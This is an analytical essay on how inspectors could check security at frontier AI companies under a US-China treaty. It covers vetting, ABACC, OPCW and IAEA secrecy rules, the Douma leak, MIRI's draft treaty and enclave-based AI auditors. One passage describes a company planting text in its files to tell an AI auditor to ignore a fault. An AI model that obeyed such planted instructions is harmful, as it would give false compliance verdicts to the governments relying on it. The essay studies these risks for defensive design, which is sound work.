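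A vetting scheme for AI inspectors might fare better in court if it covered only people who would see secrets and asked about debts, criminal records and foreign contacts instead of political opinions. American judges have generally left the government wide discretion over security clearances. The treaty would need to require every member to run such checks, or the secretariat would have background information only on its American staff.

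But even a lawful and universal vetting scheme would not address the host's main worry, which is that an inspector may be spying for his own government. A home government can protect the secretariat against other governments' spies, but it can't be expected to report its own. The FBI checks American candidates for signs that they work for Russia or China, but it won't warn a Chinese company that one of them works for the CIA. China's Ministry of State Security could certify a Chinese candidate as completely reliable, and an American company would still wonder whether he worked for the ministry. When Moscow nominated Soviet citizens for UN jobs, the KGB invented some of the careers listed on the forms.

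A spy may also use a false nationality. In June 2022 the Dutch intelligence service AIVD announced that it had stopped a GRU officer, Sergey Cherkasov, from starting an internship at the International Criminal Court in The Hague. He had lived for years as a Brazilian named Viktor Muller Ferreira, and the court had accepted him under that name. The Dutch refused him entry that April and sent him back to Brazil, where a court sentenced him to fifteen years in prison for using false documents.

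Excluding Russians would not have kept him out, and he would have counted towards the court's geographical spread. He was exposed by a national intelligence service rather than by the organisation's own recruitment, and he had to cross that country's border to start work. An AI secretariat with its headquarters in the Netherlands might be equally lucky, but the host of an inspection shouldn't count on it.

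The inspected states would therefore do most of the real vetting, once they received the names. American and Chinese intelligence could each check a Brazilian inspector's life story against their own records, without having to tell the secretariat what they found. Thirty days is a short time for this, given that Cherkasov spent years building his identity. A secretariat with fifty inspectors and low turnover could give its members six months. It could also invite members to warn it in confidence about a candidate, though it would have trouble telling an honest warning from an attempt to get rid of a good inspector.

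Smaller members would depend on the intelligence their allies chose to share. A British or Korean company might learn that its inspector was a spy only if the US government told the British or Korean government, and US officials might prefer to keep the inspector under surveillance instead.

A host that receives a rival's own officials can skip the vetting and spend the money on escorts.

### How Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

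Argentina and Brazil found an arrangement between the two models. In the 1980s both could enrich uranium, and neither had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1990 their experts began to draft common rules for keeping track of nuclear material. According to *Afternoon Session*, a mid-1990s talk by Marzo, a Brazilian officer of the agency that resulted, the experts first expected Brazil's nuclear commission to inspect Argentina and Argentina's to inspect Brazil. In 1991 the two governments instead created a joint agency, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), which has its headquarters in Rio de Janeiro.

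ABACC pairs nearly every Argentine post with a Brazilian one. Its governing Commission has two members from each country, each technical department has one officer from each, and the top job alternates between the countries every year. Few of the inspectors are permanent staff. The governments suggest names, the Commission approves a list, and the secretariat chooses people from it for each visit. The list had about 35 experts from each country when Marzo spoke, and slides from 2019, *ABACC and the safeguards regional system*, put it at about 50.

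ABACC has Brazilians inspect in Argentina and Argentines inspect in Brazil, which it says keeps the results impartial. Marzo described teams of two, in which a specialist in nuclear accounting checked the books while someone who had run or designed a similar plant looked for changes to the equipment. The agency could borrow such people for a few days from their regular jobs at enrichment plants and reactors, whereas a full-time secretariat would have had to persuade them to resign.

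ABACC also hides its inspection plans from half of its staff. One of Brazil's enrichment plants is on a navy base, and inspectors can arrive there unannounced. Marzo's Argentine counterpart would tell him only that a visit was likely within about a month, then organise it without him. Marzo learned the rest afterwards. The operator could delay the inspectors at the gate for at most two hours. A joint AI agency could likewise keep an American officer from knowing about a coming visit to an American company, so that the officer could not warn the company.

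Marzo described an operator who refused to give the inspectors information they had asked for. The agency informed its four commissioners by fax. One of them told his foreign minister, who told the president, and a week later the inspectors had what they needed. At the IAEA, he said, the same problem would have waited months for the next Board meeting. He was talking about his own employer, and he also said he had never felt pressure from either government. But the agency has lasted, and *30 years of ABACC* (Marzo, Maceiras and colleagues, 2021) counts more than 3,200 inspections and 75 plants and other sites under its control. The agency carried out 114 inspections in 2020, despite the pandemic.

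In crossed inspections under an agreement between the United States and China, Americans would inspect the Chinese companies and Chinese inspectors would inspect the American ones. This is attractive because the two countries have most of the people who understand frontier AI, so nobody would need to search for neutral experts, who are very scarce. The joint agency, with equal numbers from both sides, would choose the inspectors for each visit, and no third government would have an inspector on the team.

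The arrangement would protect much less against espionage. ABACC pays its inspectors' travel and a generous daily allowance, but their governments pay their salaries, and they return to their usual jobs afterwards. Marzo said they were proud "because they are representing their country". An American company would again admit people on the Chinese government's payroll, chosen from names the Chinese government had suggested. They would write their reports for the joint agency, but nothing in the design would stop them from telling their ministry whatever else they had learned.

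Argentina and Brazil could accept that more easily. By 1990 their presidents had been issuing joint declarations on nuclear policy for five years, and each country had let the other's delegation visit its enrichment plant. Neither country was far ahead of the other, and Marzo said that almost everyone who understood enrichment in the two countries knew each other. He said he didn't know what would happen if relations went bad.

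The two countries also signed an agreement with the IAEA, whose inspectors visit the same plants and must reach their own conclusions. At first, five or six people might turn up at a tiny laboratory holding a few kilograms of uranium, and the IAEA's inspectors insisted on bringing their own instruments from Vienna, borrowing ABACC's only when theirs broke. Since then, the two agencies have agreed on about forty sets of procedures for sharing equipment.

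An AI inspection arrangement with a second, international team would be more credible to the rest of the world, but it would also send twice as many outsiders into the companies. Washington and Beijing might well decide that they only need to convince each other.

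## Secrecy duties, immunity and punishment for leaks

American inspectors at Russian missile bases reported to their own government, so the Russians could protect their secrets only by limiting what the inspectors saw. Inspectors from an international secretariat are forbidden to report to any government, so their host can also rely on their promise of secrecy. An AI company would depend heavily on that promise, because inspectors have to see its defences to check them. Most inspectors would probably keep the promise, but the secretariat would need a way to catch and punish those who didn't. The OPCW learned how hard that is when documents from one of its investigations in Syria leaked in 2019.

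### What a rival's inspector may repeat

New START let each government publish figures about its own forces but banned publishing inspection findings without both governments' consent. The ban kept Russian secrets out of American newspapers, but the Pentagon still received them. The INF Treaty's inspection rules also barred inspectors from disclosing what they had learned, even after they left the job, unless their own government gave permission.

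Much like diplomats, New START inspectors also had immunity from the host country's courts, which only the government that sent them could waive. If American escorts had caught a Russian inspector stealing a document, they could have sent him home, and the Russian government would have decided whether he faced a trial.

An AI agreement could easily copy these rules. They would stop Chinese inspectors from telling journalists that a Californian company had left a server exposed, which would help keep criminals from finding out. The agreement could also forbid both governments from using inspection findings for anything except judging compliance. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention already have that duty for information that the OPCW gives them in confidence. But the host couldn't tell whether the ministry that received the findings had shared them with the ministry that breaks into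 foreign networks.

### The OPCW's rules

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* sets the secrecy rules for OPCW inspectors. The OPCW may ask only for the minimum information it needs, and an inspector may not record anything she learns by accident that is unrelated to compliance. If she is looking for weapons ingredients at a pesticide plant and sees a list of customers on a desk, she may not write it down.

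Secretariat employees see confidential papers only if their work requires it, and each job has a written description of how much its holder may see. The state concerned must be notified at least 30 days before an employee gets clearance to read confidential information about it. This rule covers records clerks at headquarters as well as inspectors, but the state has an express right to refuse only inspectors.

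Employees may not disclose confidential information to unauthorised people even after they leave, and the annex sets no end to that duty. It also requires them to sign a secrecy agreement, but that agreement covers only their employment and the five years after it.

The OPCW's policy on confidentiality (2017) sorts secrets into three levels, Restricted, Protected and Highly Protected, and defines information broadly enough to include what a person remembers. Inspectors who happen to learn something sensitive but irrelevant must treat it as Highly Protected unless the host decides otherwise. An unauthorised disclosure counts as a breach regardless of intent or harm. An employee can also break the rules by handling papers so carelessly that a leak becomes likely.

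The policy also binds the observer whom an accusing state may send to a challenge inspection. He must protect any confidential information he receives, but his own government is responsible for ensuring that he does and for having penalties ready if he doesn't. If China accused an American company under such rules and its observer gave the Chinese government information he was supposed to protect, that same government would have to punish him.

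### From investigation to punishment

The Director-General must investigate when he has good reason to think someone has broken the secrecy rules, or when a member state alleges a breach. During the investigation, he can suspend a serving employee, withhold pay and cut off access to files. Staff must cooperate, but he may not coerce anyone into answering.

The OPCW has few ways to punish former staff. The Director-General can censure them in writing, bar them from working for the organisation again and take away financial entitlements, such as those from its staff savings fund. The first two penalties would matter little to a spy paid by a foreign government.

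Only a national court can impose a harsher punishment, and inspectors have immunity from national courts. The Director-General may waive that immunity only after a serious breach, once an inquiry has established who was responsible and that the leak did damage. The inspector can appeal against the waiver. Member states should then bring proceedings, but each decides for itself whether its courts have jurisdiction. They must also help with the investigation "to the extent possible", which leaves a reluctant government room to do little.

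Under paragraph 22 of the OPCW annex, the organisation is not liable for any breach of confidentiality by its staff, so a company whose secrets they leak can't expect compensation from it. A chemical company might lose the value of a recipe, but an AI company could lose a model that cost billions of dollars to develop, and the inspector responsible could repay little of that.

If a dispute over a breach involves both a state and the organisation, it goes to a Confidentiality Commission of twenty people, four from each of five regions. The commission tries to mediate and, if that fails, writes a non-binding report, although two states in dispute can agree beforehand to accept a binding decision. According to the OPCW (2016), nobody had asked the commission to resolve a dispute since its creation in 1997. In 2024 its members were preparing with a mock case, according to the OPCW Director-General's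 *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2024). States may have had little to complain about. They may also have missed some leaks, or seen no point in taking them to a body that can't order anything.

### The IAEA's duty

The IAEA makes much the same promise. INFCIRC/153, in FAS's copy, requires the agency to take "every precaution" to protect commercial and industrial secrets. The agency may not pass what it learns to any state, organisation or person, except for specific information given to its Board of Governors and to staff who need it for their work. The 1997 Model Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in states that adopt it, also requires the agency to have procedures for dealing with breaches of confidentiality.

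The agency's Statute also binds its employees to secrecy. Like other international officials, they have immunity for what they do as part of their job. The Director General must waive that immunity when he judges that it would obstruct justice and that waiving it wouldn't harm the agency's interests.

The IAEA's model agreement gives a victim more recourse than the OPCW's annex does. A state can bring a claim against the agency for damage caused by carrying out the agreement. If negotiation fails, the dispute can go to three arbitrators, whose decision binds both sides. The clause was written for things like damaged equipment as much as for leaks, so a government would first have to persuade the arbitrators that a stolen secret counted as damage. An AI company would also have to persuade its government to bring the claim.

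| | New START | IAEA model agreement | OPCW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom an inspector may tell | His own government | Colleagues who need to know | Colleagues who need to know |
| Who can waive immunity | His own government | The Director General | The Director-General |
| What a state can do about damage from a leak | Raise it with the other government | Claim against the agency | Ask for an inquiry, but the organisation isn't liable |

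### The Douma leak

In April 2018 the OPCW sent a fact-finding mission to Syria after dozens of people died in Douma, near Damascus. The mission's final report, in March 2019, found reasonable grounds to believe someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine gas, as a weapon. In May a website run by a group that disputed such findings published an internal engineering assessment of two gas cylinders from Douma. The OPCW inspector who wrote it thought someone had probably placed the cylinders there by hand, not dropped them from the air, as the Syrian air force would have done in a chemical attack.

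The inquiry ran from July 2019 to February 2020. Outside investigators interviewed 29 people and went through emails and other electronic records. Syria asked what would stop the investigators from leaking too. The OPCW replied that they had signed secrecy agreements and worked on encrypted laptops, and that it had kept all the evidence itself. Its reply is filed with the *Note Verbal* (2020) from Syria's Permanent Mission to the OPCW.

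The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) calls the two men it blamed Inspectors A and B. Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal's ruling proves them right* (2026) names them as Ian Henderson, who wrote the assessment, and Brendan Whelan, a chemist who drafted much of the mission's interim report. Both have since spoken publicly.

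According to the inquiry, the mission's leader had told Henderson not to contact outsiders about the cylinders. Henderson still recruited university professors, who believed the OPCW had engaged them. He met them abroad twice while on leave, wrote to them from his personal Gmail account and gave them a USB drive that he said held only public material. The investigators found Highly Protected documents and images on the drive. Henderson had also shown his assessment to at least seven colleagues who had no need to see it.

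Whelan left the OPCW in August 2018. The inquiry found that he kept discussing Highly Protected information with people who still worked there, some of whom had no need to know it. He also knew of Henderson's assessment before it appeared online, although Henderson finished it more than five months after Whelan left.

The inquiry called both men's breaches deliberate and serious but couldn't establish who had given the document to the website. Both had refused to cooperate, and Henderson wouldn't name the people he had shown it to.

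The penalties were light. Al-Bab reports that the OPCW suspended Henderson two days after the document appeared, shortly before his contract was due to end, and later censured both men. Whelan says it also barred him for life. Neither man is known to have faced a criminal court. The OPCW promised more training, a yearly declaration by staff that they understood the secrecy rules, and a review of those rules.

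### What the former inspectors answered

Henderson gave his side in a video to a meeting of UN Security Council members in January 2020. According to the record the United Nations (2020) circulated, he said that he was not a whistleblower and held the OPCW in the highest regard, but that science and engineering should settle the questions about Douma. He had written permission to work with a university, but the inquiry said he got it by misleading a senior official who didn't know about the team leader's ban. According to Al-Bab's *Denying the Obvious*, Henderson identified that official as the head of the OPCW's inspectors.

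Whelan (2026) argues that the OPCW used its secrecy rules to silence him. In March 2019 he wrote to the Director-General to ask for a meeting and to complain that the final report left out the opinion of German toxicologists, who he says had ruled out chlorine as the cause of death. In June he received a letter reminding him of his secrecy agreement. He then emailed two former colleagues who had met the toxicologists with him. They forwarded the message to the Director-General's chief of staff, who replied that the Director-General's instructions were "to not engage with this person".

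In late 2025 the tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes at many international bodies, ruled in Whelan's favour and awarded him €20,000 of the €350,000 he had asked for. The journalist Brian Whitaker, a longstanding critic of Whelan, writes on Al-Bab that the judges decided the case on whether the OPCW had followed due process and did not consider whether Whelan was right about Douma. Whelan, writing in The Grayzone, which had campaigned for him, presents the ruling as a wider vindication and says that the tribunal also ordered the OPCW to reverse its sanction. Both say that the OPCW lost because of how it had disciplined him.

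The case was a poor test of how the rules would work against a spy, because both men said they were trying to correct a mistake and neither was accused of selling anything. But it shows that a secretariat needs somewhere for dissenting inspectors to take their objections. An inspector at an AI secretariat might believe that her superiors deleted a finding about exposed model weights in Hangzhou because they feared China would leave the treaty. If nobody inside will listen, she may take the details of the exposure to a journalist. The treaty could let her appeal to a small outside panel with clearance to see the evidence. Some dissenters wouldn't accept the panel's answer either, but it would be harder for them to say that nobody had heard them.

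A government that breaks secrecy rules has less to fear than an employee who does. In April 2018 the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, read out part of a confidential laboratory report from the OPCW's work on the poisoning of a former GRU officer in Britain. He said it pointed to a chemical that Western armies had used. A few days later the OPCW explained that the chemical came from a control sample used to test the laboratories. Al-Bab records that the Director-General, apparently referring to this episode, told member states he did not think the secretariat should have public discussions with them.

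### Are five years long enough?

An inspector might learn of a change to a company's training procedure that cuts its cost by a third. Other laboratories are probably working on the same problem, and engineers change jobs. If a rival finds the method independently after eighteen months, a five-year secrecy agreement outlasts the secret by three and a half years. Nobody outside the companies knows how long their methods usually stay secret, and some may last much longer than this, but five years is a long time in such a fast-moving field.

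A longer agreement would add little protection for a method like this. The method is most valuable in the first few months, when the inspector is probably still employed and the OPCW's rules would fully bind him.

Other secrets last longer. A company can change a leaked password in a minute, but it can't easily move or rewire its data centre, and employees' names may stay useful for decades. An engineer with debts and a brother in Shanghai will still have that brother in six years, and may by then have been promoted to a job with access to the weights. Five years of secrecy is too short for such information. An AI secretariat could make its agreements last for life, as the United States does for people it clears to see classified information. This would cost almost nothing and would help a prosecutor, since the OPCW expects its Director-General to consider using the signed agreement in legal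 action.

Some other OPCW rules would also protect an AI company less well than a chemical plant. The ban on recording irrelevant information protects things like customer lists, but at an AI company the most dangerous facts are relevant to the inspection, so inspectors have to write them down. The OPCW also tries to store information in a form that doesn't identify the plant it came from, which can work when there are thousands of chemical plants. There are only a handful of frontier AI companies, so a reader could probably identify one from the number of chips it has.

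### Would any court try the inspector?

A Chinese employee of an AI secretariat could learn how to get into an American company's network, go home to Shanghai when his contract ended, and describe the route to the Ministry of State Security. If the company found out and the head of the secretariat waived his immunity, American prosecutors could charge him under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which allows up to fifteen years in prison for stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government. But Chinese law forbids extraditing Chinese citizens, and the two countries have no extradition treaty. A Chinese court could try him only if Chinese prosecutors charged him with helping their own government. An American who gave the CIA similar information about a Chinese company would be equally protected in the United States.

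A trial is more likely if the police catch the inspector before he leaves. In March 1949 the FBI arrested Valentin Gubitchev, a Soviet engineer on the UN's staff in New York, with Judith Coplon, a Justice Department employee who was carrying secret government papers. The court rejected his claim of diplomatic immunity, and a jury convicted him the next year. The judge sentenced him to fifteen years but suspended the sentence on condition that he leave the country, and he sailed home within weeks.

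An inspector who sells secrets to a foreign government runs a greater risk of prosecution than one who passes them to his own. If a Brazilian inspector took Chinese money, Brazil would have no obvious reason to protect him and might willingly prosecute him. The threat of a trial is therefore most effective against bribery and least effective against the inspector an American company would fear most, a Chinese citizen who helps China.

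The treaty could require every member to make leaking inspection secrets a crime, wherever its citizens commit it, and to prosecute or extradite anyone accused of it. Treaties against aircraft hijacking have a similar rule. This would help where a country lacked a suitable law. A government might still be reluctant to convict its own agent, but refusing both to prosecute and to extradite would be a public breach of the treaty.

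The secretariat could hold back part of each inspector's pay for some years after he left and keep it if he broke his secrecy agreement, which would be easier than prosecuting him in another country. It would still have to prove the leak by a procedure that would survive an appeal, which the OPCW failed to do in Whelan's case.

### Tracing a leak from memory

The investigators of the Douma leak had a published document, a USB drive, email records and 29 witnesses, but still couldn't find out who had sent the document to the website. An inspector could describe from memory how a company's cooling system connects to its servers, without using a document, USB drive or email that investigators could trace.

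A document's wording can also reveal a leak. Al-Bab compares Henderson's assessment with a letter that Russia sent to the OPCW more than two weeks before the assessment appeared online. Several sentences make the same point in the same order with slightly different words, so Russia had probably seen a copy. The comparison doesn't show who supplied the copy, but it narrows down when. A conversation in Shanghai couldn't be checked this way because it leaves no text.

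If thieves got in through a fault in the cooling system, the company would have to suspect its contractors, its own engineers and the equipment's manufacturer, as well as the inspectors. If six inspectors and forty employees had known about the fault, all forty-six would be suspects. The escorts' notes on what each inspector saw could rule out some of the inspectors.

A company could also try to identify a leaker by showing each of the six inspectors a different decoy, such as an unused account that leads to nothing valuable. If somebody later tried to log in to one of these accounts, the company would have a good idea which inspector had leaked it. Intelligence services have long looked for leakers in this way. The method works only if the thief uses the decoy, and a service with two recruits on the team could compare what each had seen and avoid the decoys.

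The company would also be deceiving inspectors about the security they had come to check. A company caught with an undeclared account could claim that the account was a decoy. To prevent this, the company could give the head of the secretariat a sealed list of decoys before the visit, but that would add one more person who could leak it.

Decoys do little to protect algorithmic secrets. If a laboratory in Beijing starts feeding data to its models in the same order as a company in California, its researchers may have discovered that order independently. A false training method would expose a spy only if the rival spent money testing it and the American company found out, but the company couldn't see inside the rival's laboratory. The company would do better to keep its training methods from inspectors, who could check most of its security without seeing them.

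## Who receives the findings, and what can be kept from them

An inspector who promises secrecy must still share her findings with the people she reports to. Suppose a secretariat sends a Finnish inspector into a Californian company, and she finds that contractors can reach the model weights through the cooling system. If the treaty entitles China to her full report, China learns of the flaw without recruiting a spy, much as it would have from its own inspector.

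Existing treaty bodies share some findings more widely than others. After a routine visit to a chemical plant, OPCW inspectors write a confidential report for the inspected state and the Director-General, and it may contain only facts relevant to compliance. After a challenge inspection, the final report goes to every member state. The IAEA reports to its Board of Governors, on which the United States and China normally both sit, and its confidential reports on Iran have often reached journalists within a day or so. An AI treaty that copied the rule for challenge inspections would send any evidence of a company's careless security to every government that signed.

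### A draft treaty that gives both powers everything

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contains a full draft treaty. It is meant to stop companies from building AI much more capable than people until someone knows how to make it safe. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed. It would require approval for runs above 10^22 operations, which sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips could reach in about a week.

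Article III creates a Coalition Technical Body that looks much like an international secretariat, with a Director-General and technical divisions. An Executive Council oversees it, and the council's only members at first are the United States and China. The council appoints and can recall the Director-General and pays the technical body's budget, and either member can veto the body's decisions. Other countries might join the council later.

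Article IV covers training runs between the two thresholds. Before a run starts, the company's government reports it to the technical body, whose staff may examine all the training code and data under supervision, with a log of who looked at what. American and Chinese inspectors on site must then both approve the run in writing, and either can demand changes. The inspectors may not take storage devices or data out of the building.

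Article IV requires the inspected country to give the technical body checkpoints of the model (saved copies of its weights) on request, including the final version. Article X says that the technical body gives the United States and China all the information it receives or generates, and that it "does not filter or withhold information" from them. Taken literally, the two articles would give China the weights of a finished American model, even though a Chinese inspector at the same site would be forbidden to leave with a USB stick.

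The drafters may not have intended this, and they leave the details of monitoring to an annex. The loss would also be smaller than it sounds, because the permitted models would be modest and use only techniques on an approved list. An agreement on developer security, however, would probably leave companies free to keep building more powerful models, so it would need an explicit exception for weights.

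Research is harder to monitor than training runs, so Article IX relies more on interviews and auditors. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who had worked on banned topics, and the researcher's own government could sit in. The two countries would also place auditors inside some high-risk organisations. Reports to the Executive Council would leave out as much sensitive information as possible, but the interviewers would still know which researchers had seemed unhappy.

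A challenge inspection team must be acceptable to both the inspected country and the country that requested the visit. The host must admit the team within 24 hours, but no country has to accept more than twenty such visits a year. The council must also approve each visit by consensus, so the United States and China could each block any challenge inspection on its own territory. Inspectors may pass on only what is relevant to the agreement.

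The host's best protection is in Article VII, which allows more automated checks and less physical access for foreigners at sites that matter to national security. This protects the host because the technical body can't forward information it never collected. Scher and colleagues have military and intelligence data centres in mind, and concede that other countries might find the exception unfair. An AI company with defence contracts would have a good claim to this status, even if its security were poor.

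### The earlier version

An earlier draft on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gave more of this work to an international body. That body's own officials made up the challenge teams, and both the inspected country and the accuser had to approve them. In the later text, inspectors need only be acceptable to both sides, so they could be national officials. Both versions have the same limit of twenty visits and the same 24-hour deadline.

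The older version also let the Executive Council approve a challenge inspection by majority vote, so a council of more than two members could order an inspection that the inspected country opposed. Its article on inspections had no clause passing everything to Washington and Beijing.

Scher and colleagues include such a clause in their agreement because they believe that the United States and China will each insist on verification based on their own analysis, and that two separate analyses make a mistake less likely. The clause also lets both countries keep using their intelligence services as they do now. If the technical body could remove things from its reports, a government would have to wonder what it had removed and who had asked it to.

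The argument for letting a rival state recheck findings is strong for checks on computing power. A Chinese analyst who doubts that an American data centre stayed below a threshold can recalculate its computing use from its electricity readings, and would learn little else of great value. But to recheck a finding that a company's network is secure, she would need the network plan, the list of accounts and the results of attempted break-ins, all of which would help a Chinese hacker.

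The draft's commentary suggests borrowing a rule from intelligence sharing, under which a government may not pass on information it receives without the supplier's consent. This would help keep an American company's security weaknesses from Russia, but China would already know about them.

### Narrowing the channel

The opposing view is that a treaty should limit what any government receives, whoever carries out the inspection. The most developed version is Daley's filterability, which means separating the answer about compliance from all other information. It builds on Vaynman's idea that a state must be able to demonstrate control over the information it collects. The inspected side could check what the inspectors collected, what they kept and whom they told.

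Before using any method, Daley's jointly governed secretariat would specify whom the method had to protect against and test what leaked when somebody asked many questions or combined the answers with other information. Answers that look harmless on their own can reveal more together. Repeated confirmations about chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of broken chips could show how reliable a country's computers are. Similarly, if a company passed a security check in March and failed it in September, its rivals would learn roughly when something went wrong.

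The IAEA examines some sensitive information only on the inspected state's premises, which is a simple way to limit what leaves a site. The agency doesn't need a copy if it can come back and look again. An AI company could likewise keep its network plans in a locked room, where inspectors would read them without phones or notebooks. The secretariat would then have no file for a hacker to steal, though inspectors could still pass on what they remembered.

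Filtering reports therefore makes the choice of employer more important. If both governments receive everything, it hardly matters whether the inspector works for one of them. If the treaty allows them only a one-word answer, most of what is worth stealing is in the inspector's memory. An inspector who works for the Chinese government can describe it in Beijing without breaking any rule on written reports, while one who works for a secretariat would have to betray her employer to do so.

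Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, points out that engineers can build software that keeps no record of what it inspects, whereas a human inspector can't be made to forget. The usual tool is an enclave, a sealed part of a processor that runs a program without letting the machine's owner see inside. The chip signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the program. If a company and a foreign government have both read that program and know that it can only output "yes" or "no", the company could give it confidential files and the government could trust the answer without seeing the files.

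A single chip may not be trustworthy enough for this, since its manufacturer could have built in a secret way to read it. The Oxford group's jointly checked data centre is meant to address that problem. Harack and colleagues describe how the two sides could check the hardware and the code, and consider sealed enclosures of different sizes around the equipment. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper on MIRI's site, proposes repeating each calculation on several kinds of trusted machine, disconnecting the equipment from outside networks and wiping its memory.

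The company also needs to know what information left the sealed machine. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) offers a design in which one enclave runs the AI system and another records the system's declared disclosures. The design is meant for companies that handle customers' private data, but an inspected developer would want the same kind of record.

### An AI inspector that answers in one word

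Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, built a prototype inspector that answers questions about private files. He works at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government research funder. The process runs like this:

1. The company computes a digital fingerprint of every file, so that it can't quietly swap one during the audit.
2. An AI auditor, whose code both sides can read, starts up in an enclave. It can list, search and open the files.
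3. The outside party sends the auditor questions and receives one of four answers: true, false, unsure or error. The company sets a limit on questions, for example forty.
4. The company and the auditor both sign a running record of what the auditor read. The auditor's detailed reasoning goes into an encrypted log that only the company can open.

An answer chosen from four options carries at most two bits of information, so a session of forty answers carries at most 80 bits. A terabyte of model weights is eight trillion bits, so copying the weights through the auditor's answers would take about a hundred billion sessions.

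Rowstron calculated this ceiling but didn't measure what a hostile questioner could extract. The prototype ran on an ordinary processor that imitated an enclave, and the auditor sent material to Google's Gemini model for analysis, so Google could have seen some of the files. Daley mentions a study that measured and reduced leakage, but only in six limited verification tasks.

Limiting the number of questions protects the weights well but does little to hide the company's weak points, because eighty bits is a lot when the secret is small. Someone looking for the one unpatched server among a thousand could find it in ten yes-or-no questions by asking whether it was in the first half of the list, then halving what remained each time. Finding out whether contractors can reach the weights through the cooling system takes only one question.

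The two sides could instead agree on the questions beforehand. *Auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* describes a system in which an open-source language model in a real enclave runs only commands both parties have accepted. An American company would refuse the question about the cooling system, and a Chinese reader would then not know whether anyone had inspected it.

Rowstron tested his auditor's accuracy on 21 sets of code that researchers had published with academic papers. The auditor had to answer whether the code did what the paper described and whether there was good evidence that the code had produced the paper's results. It also answered three questions about the quality of the code itself, including whether its cryptography was correct. When Rowstron repeated the test with the wrong paper attached to each set, the auditor correctly answered "no" to both questions about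 the paper every time.

The code was the same in both rounds, but across the 21 sets of code, 18 of the 63 answers to the other three questions changed, or 29 per cent. Rowstron thought the changed answers were mostly borderline cases, and warned readers to study the detailed verdict instead of relying on its final word. Newer models would probably be more consistent, but a question such as "Is this company's staff vetting adequate?" would still have many borderline cases.

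A dishonest company could also plant text in its files telling the auditor to ignore a fault. Rowstron accepts that he can't reliably prevent this. He relies on the signed record to preserve the evidence, so that a suspicious customer could take the company to court. But no court could make a Californian company open its log for a Chinese ministry. A treaty could require the company to give the head of the secretariat a spare key, but then the company would again have to trust an outsider.

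Google ran into other practical problems in a pilot with AVERI, an American nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI companies. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), a review of recent work, reports that the pilot used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models. Rebuilding the model entirely from public software would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI accepted that it could not inspect all the code. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation. AVERI could accept that, but the Chinese government probably wouldn't, and Washington would be just as wary of a certificate signed by Huawei. The estimated computing overhead was under 5 per cent, and most of the expense was in legal agreements and code review.

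### Which security claims fit into one word?

Inspectors can reduce a chip count to a yes or no without losing much, and researchers are making it possible to check some uses of the chips with a yes or no too. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) covers checks on a model that is already in use. Repeating a model's calculation normally gives a slightly different answer, and the difference can conceal cheating. An operator can make the repeat match exactly by recording one extra value per step, the number of requests the chips handled together.

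An exact match would also rule out small variations in a model's answers, which a thief could use to smuggle information out of a data centre. For other traffic, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would tap a data centre's network connections and record fingerprints of everything that passed. The two sides could later check samples in a facility that kept the contents private. The device is only a schematic design, but if it worked, a secretariat could report whether the samples it checked matched what the company had declared.

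Other parts of a company's defences could also produce a pass or a fail, though each pass depends on something its reader can't see.

| Claim about the company | How a check could produce a yes or no | What the reader of a "pass" must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Listed chips keep the weights encrypted in memory | The chips attest to their settings | The chip maker, and that the company has no unlisted copy |
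| No unexplained transfer left the data centre | A device on the cables compares traffic with declared work | That it covers every cable, and that nobody carried out a drive |
| Only approved people logged in to the servers holding the weights | A program compares the login records with the approved list | That the records are complete, and that everyone on the list needs access |
| Former employees lost access within a day | A program compares staff records with active accounts | That the company listed all its accounts, including contractors' |
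| Everyone with access has passed vetting | Somebody counts the certificates | That the vetting would have caught a spy |
| Guards respond to an alarm within ten minutes | Inspectors set off an alarm without warning | That nobody tipped off the guards, and that the test resembled a real attack |
| A skilled foreign service could not steal the weights | None: a team can only report that it tried and failed | The team's skill, effort and honesty |

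The claims near the top are narrow, and a machine could check most of them. Governments want to know whether the last one is true. A company could pass every other check and still fail that one, for example because an administrator reused a work password at home, or because two harmless-looking permissions together opened a way in. An inspector notices these problems by looking at parts of the company that no one thought to include on the checklist.

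A zero-knowledge proof convinces the checker that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. These proofs work well for exact mathematical statements. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) considers harder cases, such as an AI system that uses an employee's medical records to judge whether he is fit for work. His employer wants to know that the judgement is sound without reading the records. A Chinese official reading a one-word verdict on an American company's defences is in a similar position, except that the company may be trying to fool the examiner.

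Even a good method can prove only the exact statement it tests. "The company meets the standard" could mean that it met 200 requirements, or that it met 170 and the inspectors judged the rest unimportant. The two governments would have to agree publicly on the standard, the number of failures it allows and how long a pass lasts. They could also agree on how confident the inspectors must be. Publishing these terms would make a pass much more informative and give a thief little information about any particular company.

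The reader would still have to trust whoever made the judgement. Daley's proposal for testing how states might evade limits on training could help. A panel that both sides trusted would run the sensitive tests, keep the methods secret and publish its conclusions with the range of uncertainty. To check a developer's security, a similar panel could attack its network for six weeks and report only that it had not reached the weights. Beijing would have to believe that the panel had tried hard, and the company would have to let a few very capable outsiders learn how it defends itself.

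### What to do with a "fail"

Reporting only a "fail" still exposes a company, because foreign intelligence services can infer that breaking in may be worth the effort, even if they don't learn how. Reporting a separate result for each of 200 requirements would be worse, because they could see from the failures where to start.

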